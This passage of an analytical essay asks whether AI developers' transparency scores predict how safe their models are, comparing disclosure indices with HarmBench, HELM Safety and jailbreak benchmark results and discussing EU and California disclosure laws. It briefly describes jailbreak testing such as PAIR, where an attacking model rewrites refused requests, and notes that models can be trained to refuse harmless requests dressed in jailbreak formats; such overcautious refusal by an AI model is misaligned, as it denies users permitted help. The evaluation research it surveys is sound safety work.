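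*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, gives Llama 3.1 70B a HarmBench score of 80.6 out of 100. That score isn't comparable with Maverick's 0.66 because Ai2 used a different program to judge the answers. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest a sharp decline in safety.

In Ai2's results, Mistral's Ministral 8B scored 53.4 on HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.8 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 84.1. All three models came out in 2024, when Mistral and Meta were only five points apart on the Index, so similar disclosure scores went with very different behavior. To find out whether Mistral's models became less safe as its Index score fell, someone would have to run Medium 3 through the same test. Because Medium 3 is closed, the result would also reflect any filters on the service.

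### IBM's Granite

If disclosure reflects safety work, IBM's 95 points should mean that its model is one of the safest. Wan and colleagues observe that nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples they supplied, which shows that IBM knows how to fill in the form. IBM also earned points by saying that it had not collected new data from human workers. That statement satisfied three indicators, which cover the source of such data, the instructions to workers and their pay. These answers are honest, but they don't show whether Granite refuses harmful requests.

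The Future of Life Institute's list of HELM Safety scores leaves out IBM. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B on its *Safety on Safety Evaluation Suite* page. The model belongs to the same Granite release that the Index scored. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Developer | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Ai2 | 0.911 |
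| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2 | 0.876 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Alibaba | 0.784 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | IBM | 0.743 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | 0.734 |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss universities | 0.711 |

Granite did slightly worse than Qwen 3, although IBM scored 95 on the Index and Alibaba 26. The other models show no clear pattern either. Ai2 and the Swiss group both publish their weights, training data and code, but their models are at opposite ends of the table.

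The models' similar size makes the comparison fairer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with plain requests and then with jailbreaks. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points on average, but by about 21 points for the three smaller models, so the average change for the five larger ones must have been about zero. Maple and colleagues call the effect of size tentative because they tested so few models, but it is enough reason not to compare an 8-billion-parameter Granite with Meta's or DeepSeek's flagship.

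The table is still weak evidence. The figures appear to come from Ai2, which may have tuned its own models with these tests in mind, though that wouldn't explain why Granite and Qwen scored so similarly. The test also covers Granite alone, while IBM may have put much of its safety work into a separate guard model. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* promotes Granite Guardian to business customers as a way to detect risks in the prompts and responses of any AI model. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, versions of Guardian hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which compares guard models. A customer who runs Granite with Guardian may be much better protected than the score of 0.743 suggests.

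The safety of Ai2's larger model varied widely between versions, even though Ai2 publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first version of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gave safe answers to only 20.2% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 59.0% for Qwen 3 32B. An updated version reached 54.7%. Ai2 deserves credit for publishing the poor result, but anyone who judged the first version by Ai2's openness would have expected it to resist jailbreaks better than Qwen.

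Later Qwen models seem to be safer still. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of models on safety, security and privacy, gives four Qwen3.5 models between 98.7 and 99.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, and DeepSeek-R1 51.8. The tests included PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites its request after each refusal. Alibaba had earned none of the ten points on risks and mitigations for Qwen 3, while DeepSeek had earned two for R1.

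These results don't prove that Alibaba was doing good safety work without disclosing it. Qwen3.5 is a newer generation than the model the Index scored, and most of Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Qwen3-32B had succeeded. Maple and colleagues also warn that a developer can train a model to recognize typical jailbreak formats, so that it refuses even when the request inside is harmless. But if Alibaba's safety training did improve that much between the two generations, a score based on the documents for Qwen 3 did not indicate the improvement.

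### Documents that arrived after the weights

DeepSeek published its safety report on R1 after releasing the model. The report didn't change the weights, so it didn't affect the model's safety. The safety training it describes took place before the release, so DeepSeek had done safety work that it hadn't yet disclosed, as the documentation explanation predicts.

Someone who took the lack of disclosure as a bad sign would have underestimated the safety training but correctly expected jailbreaks to be easy, as outsiders found. Documents can be good evidence that a developer worked on safety but poor evidence that the work succeeded.

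### Lawsuits and business customers

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold risk results because they fear lawsuits. That fear explains better than documentation capacity why 12 of the 13 companies in the Index published capability evaluations with their models, but only four published risk evaluations. The same staff could write up both, so a shortage of writers can't account for the difference. Either the companies ran fewer risk tests or they had stronger reasons to keep the results private. In Verrecchia's terms, publishing a good capability score benefits a company more than it costs, while publishing a risk score has a cost even when the score is fairly good.

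Business customers, however, may push developers to disclose more, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and wants to know what they are. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5.

This helps explain IBM's score but not the differences among the five developers. Wan and colleagues class Meta as a consumer company and the other four as mixed, because they offer both a phone app and paid access for programmers. Yet those four companies' scores range from 18 points for Mistral to 41 for Google.

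### Legal duties to disclose

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had obligations since 2 August 2025, and the EU has been able to penalize violations since 2 August 2026. Signing the Code of Practice is one way for a developer to show that it complies. For the models with the greatest potential for harm, the Code requires a safety framework, a document explaining how the company will identify and limit severe risks. The developer must give this to the EU's AI Office but doesn't have to publish it.

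California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

| Developer | EU Code of Practice, late 2025 | Duty to publish a framework under SB 53 |
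|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | Far above the revenue threshold; depends on training compute |
| Meta | Not signed | Far above the revenue threshold; depends on training compute |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Far above the revenue threshold; depends on training compute |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Depends on both revenue and training compute |
| Mistral | Signed | Depends on both revenue and training compute |

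Outsiders often can't tell which models are above the compute threshold. In the 2025 Index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used. IBM, which had the most complete disclosure of any developer, reported 5.66 × 10²³ operations for Granite 3.0 8B. That is less than a hundredth of California's threshold and well below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, so the model is too small for either law's strictest duties.

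Companies that signed the Code, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others. Among the five developers there is almost no difference, with an average of 29.5 points for Google and Mistral, which signed, and 29.7 for Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't. Wan and colleagues believe the Code came too late to affect the 2025 scores. They expect a separate EU rule to raise scores in later editions, because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data whether or not they signed the Code.

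### What silence means when disclosure is compulsory

Once the law requires a document, a missing one can mean that the developer is breaking the law, isn't covered by it for that model, or gave the document to a regulator. Mistral signed the EU Code, so it may send the AI Office safety information that the public never sees, which makes its public silence weaker evidence about its safety work than it was in 2023. DeepSeek may publish no framework for California because it falls below the thresholds, a reason unrelated to how safe its models are.

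Having the document also becomes less informative, because careless developers have to produce one too, so readers have to look at what it commits the company to. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, which leaves them free not to take them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and warned that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does.

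California's fines could make this worse. If a developer promises not to release any model with an attack success rate above 5% and then does, anyone with the weights can prove it, but a broken promise of "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to prove. It is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, but a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer promise. The law could therefore produce more documents with fewer of the hard facts that distinguished the cleaner companies in Clarkson's study.

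### Whether capacity and safety work grow together

The two explanations may be compatible. A developer can't honestly publish an attack success rate until someone has measured it, and once the figure is public, the developer has a reason to improve it. The routines that produce good documents, such as keeping records of tests and naming the people responsible for each risk, also help developers find and fix problems. IBM gives an outside auditor access to its training data as part of certifying how it manages AI. Anthropic and OpenAI fit this argument because they did well on both the ten safety indicators and Stanford's benchmarks.

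This argument is convincing for documents that contain test results, but much weaker for the other disclosures that earn points in the Index. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, and the people who record where training data came from may have no role in how a model responds to a request for malware. Meta has ample staff for both documentation and safety work, but persistent attackers could still usually jailbreak Llama 3.3.

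The new laws could help separate the two explanations because they force some developers to write more. Researchers could run the same attacks on models released before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and compare developers covered by the law with those that aren't. If writing documents leads companies to do more safety work, models from the covered developers should improve more than the others. If the covered developers' documents get longer but attack success rates on their models fall no faster than on other models, the extra pages came only from the capacity to write documents.
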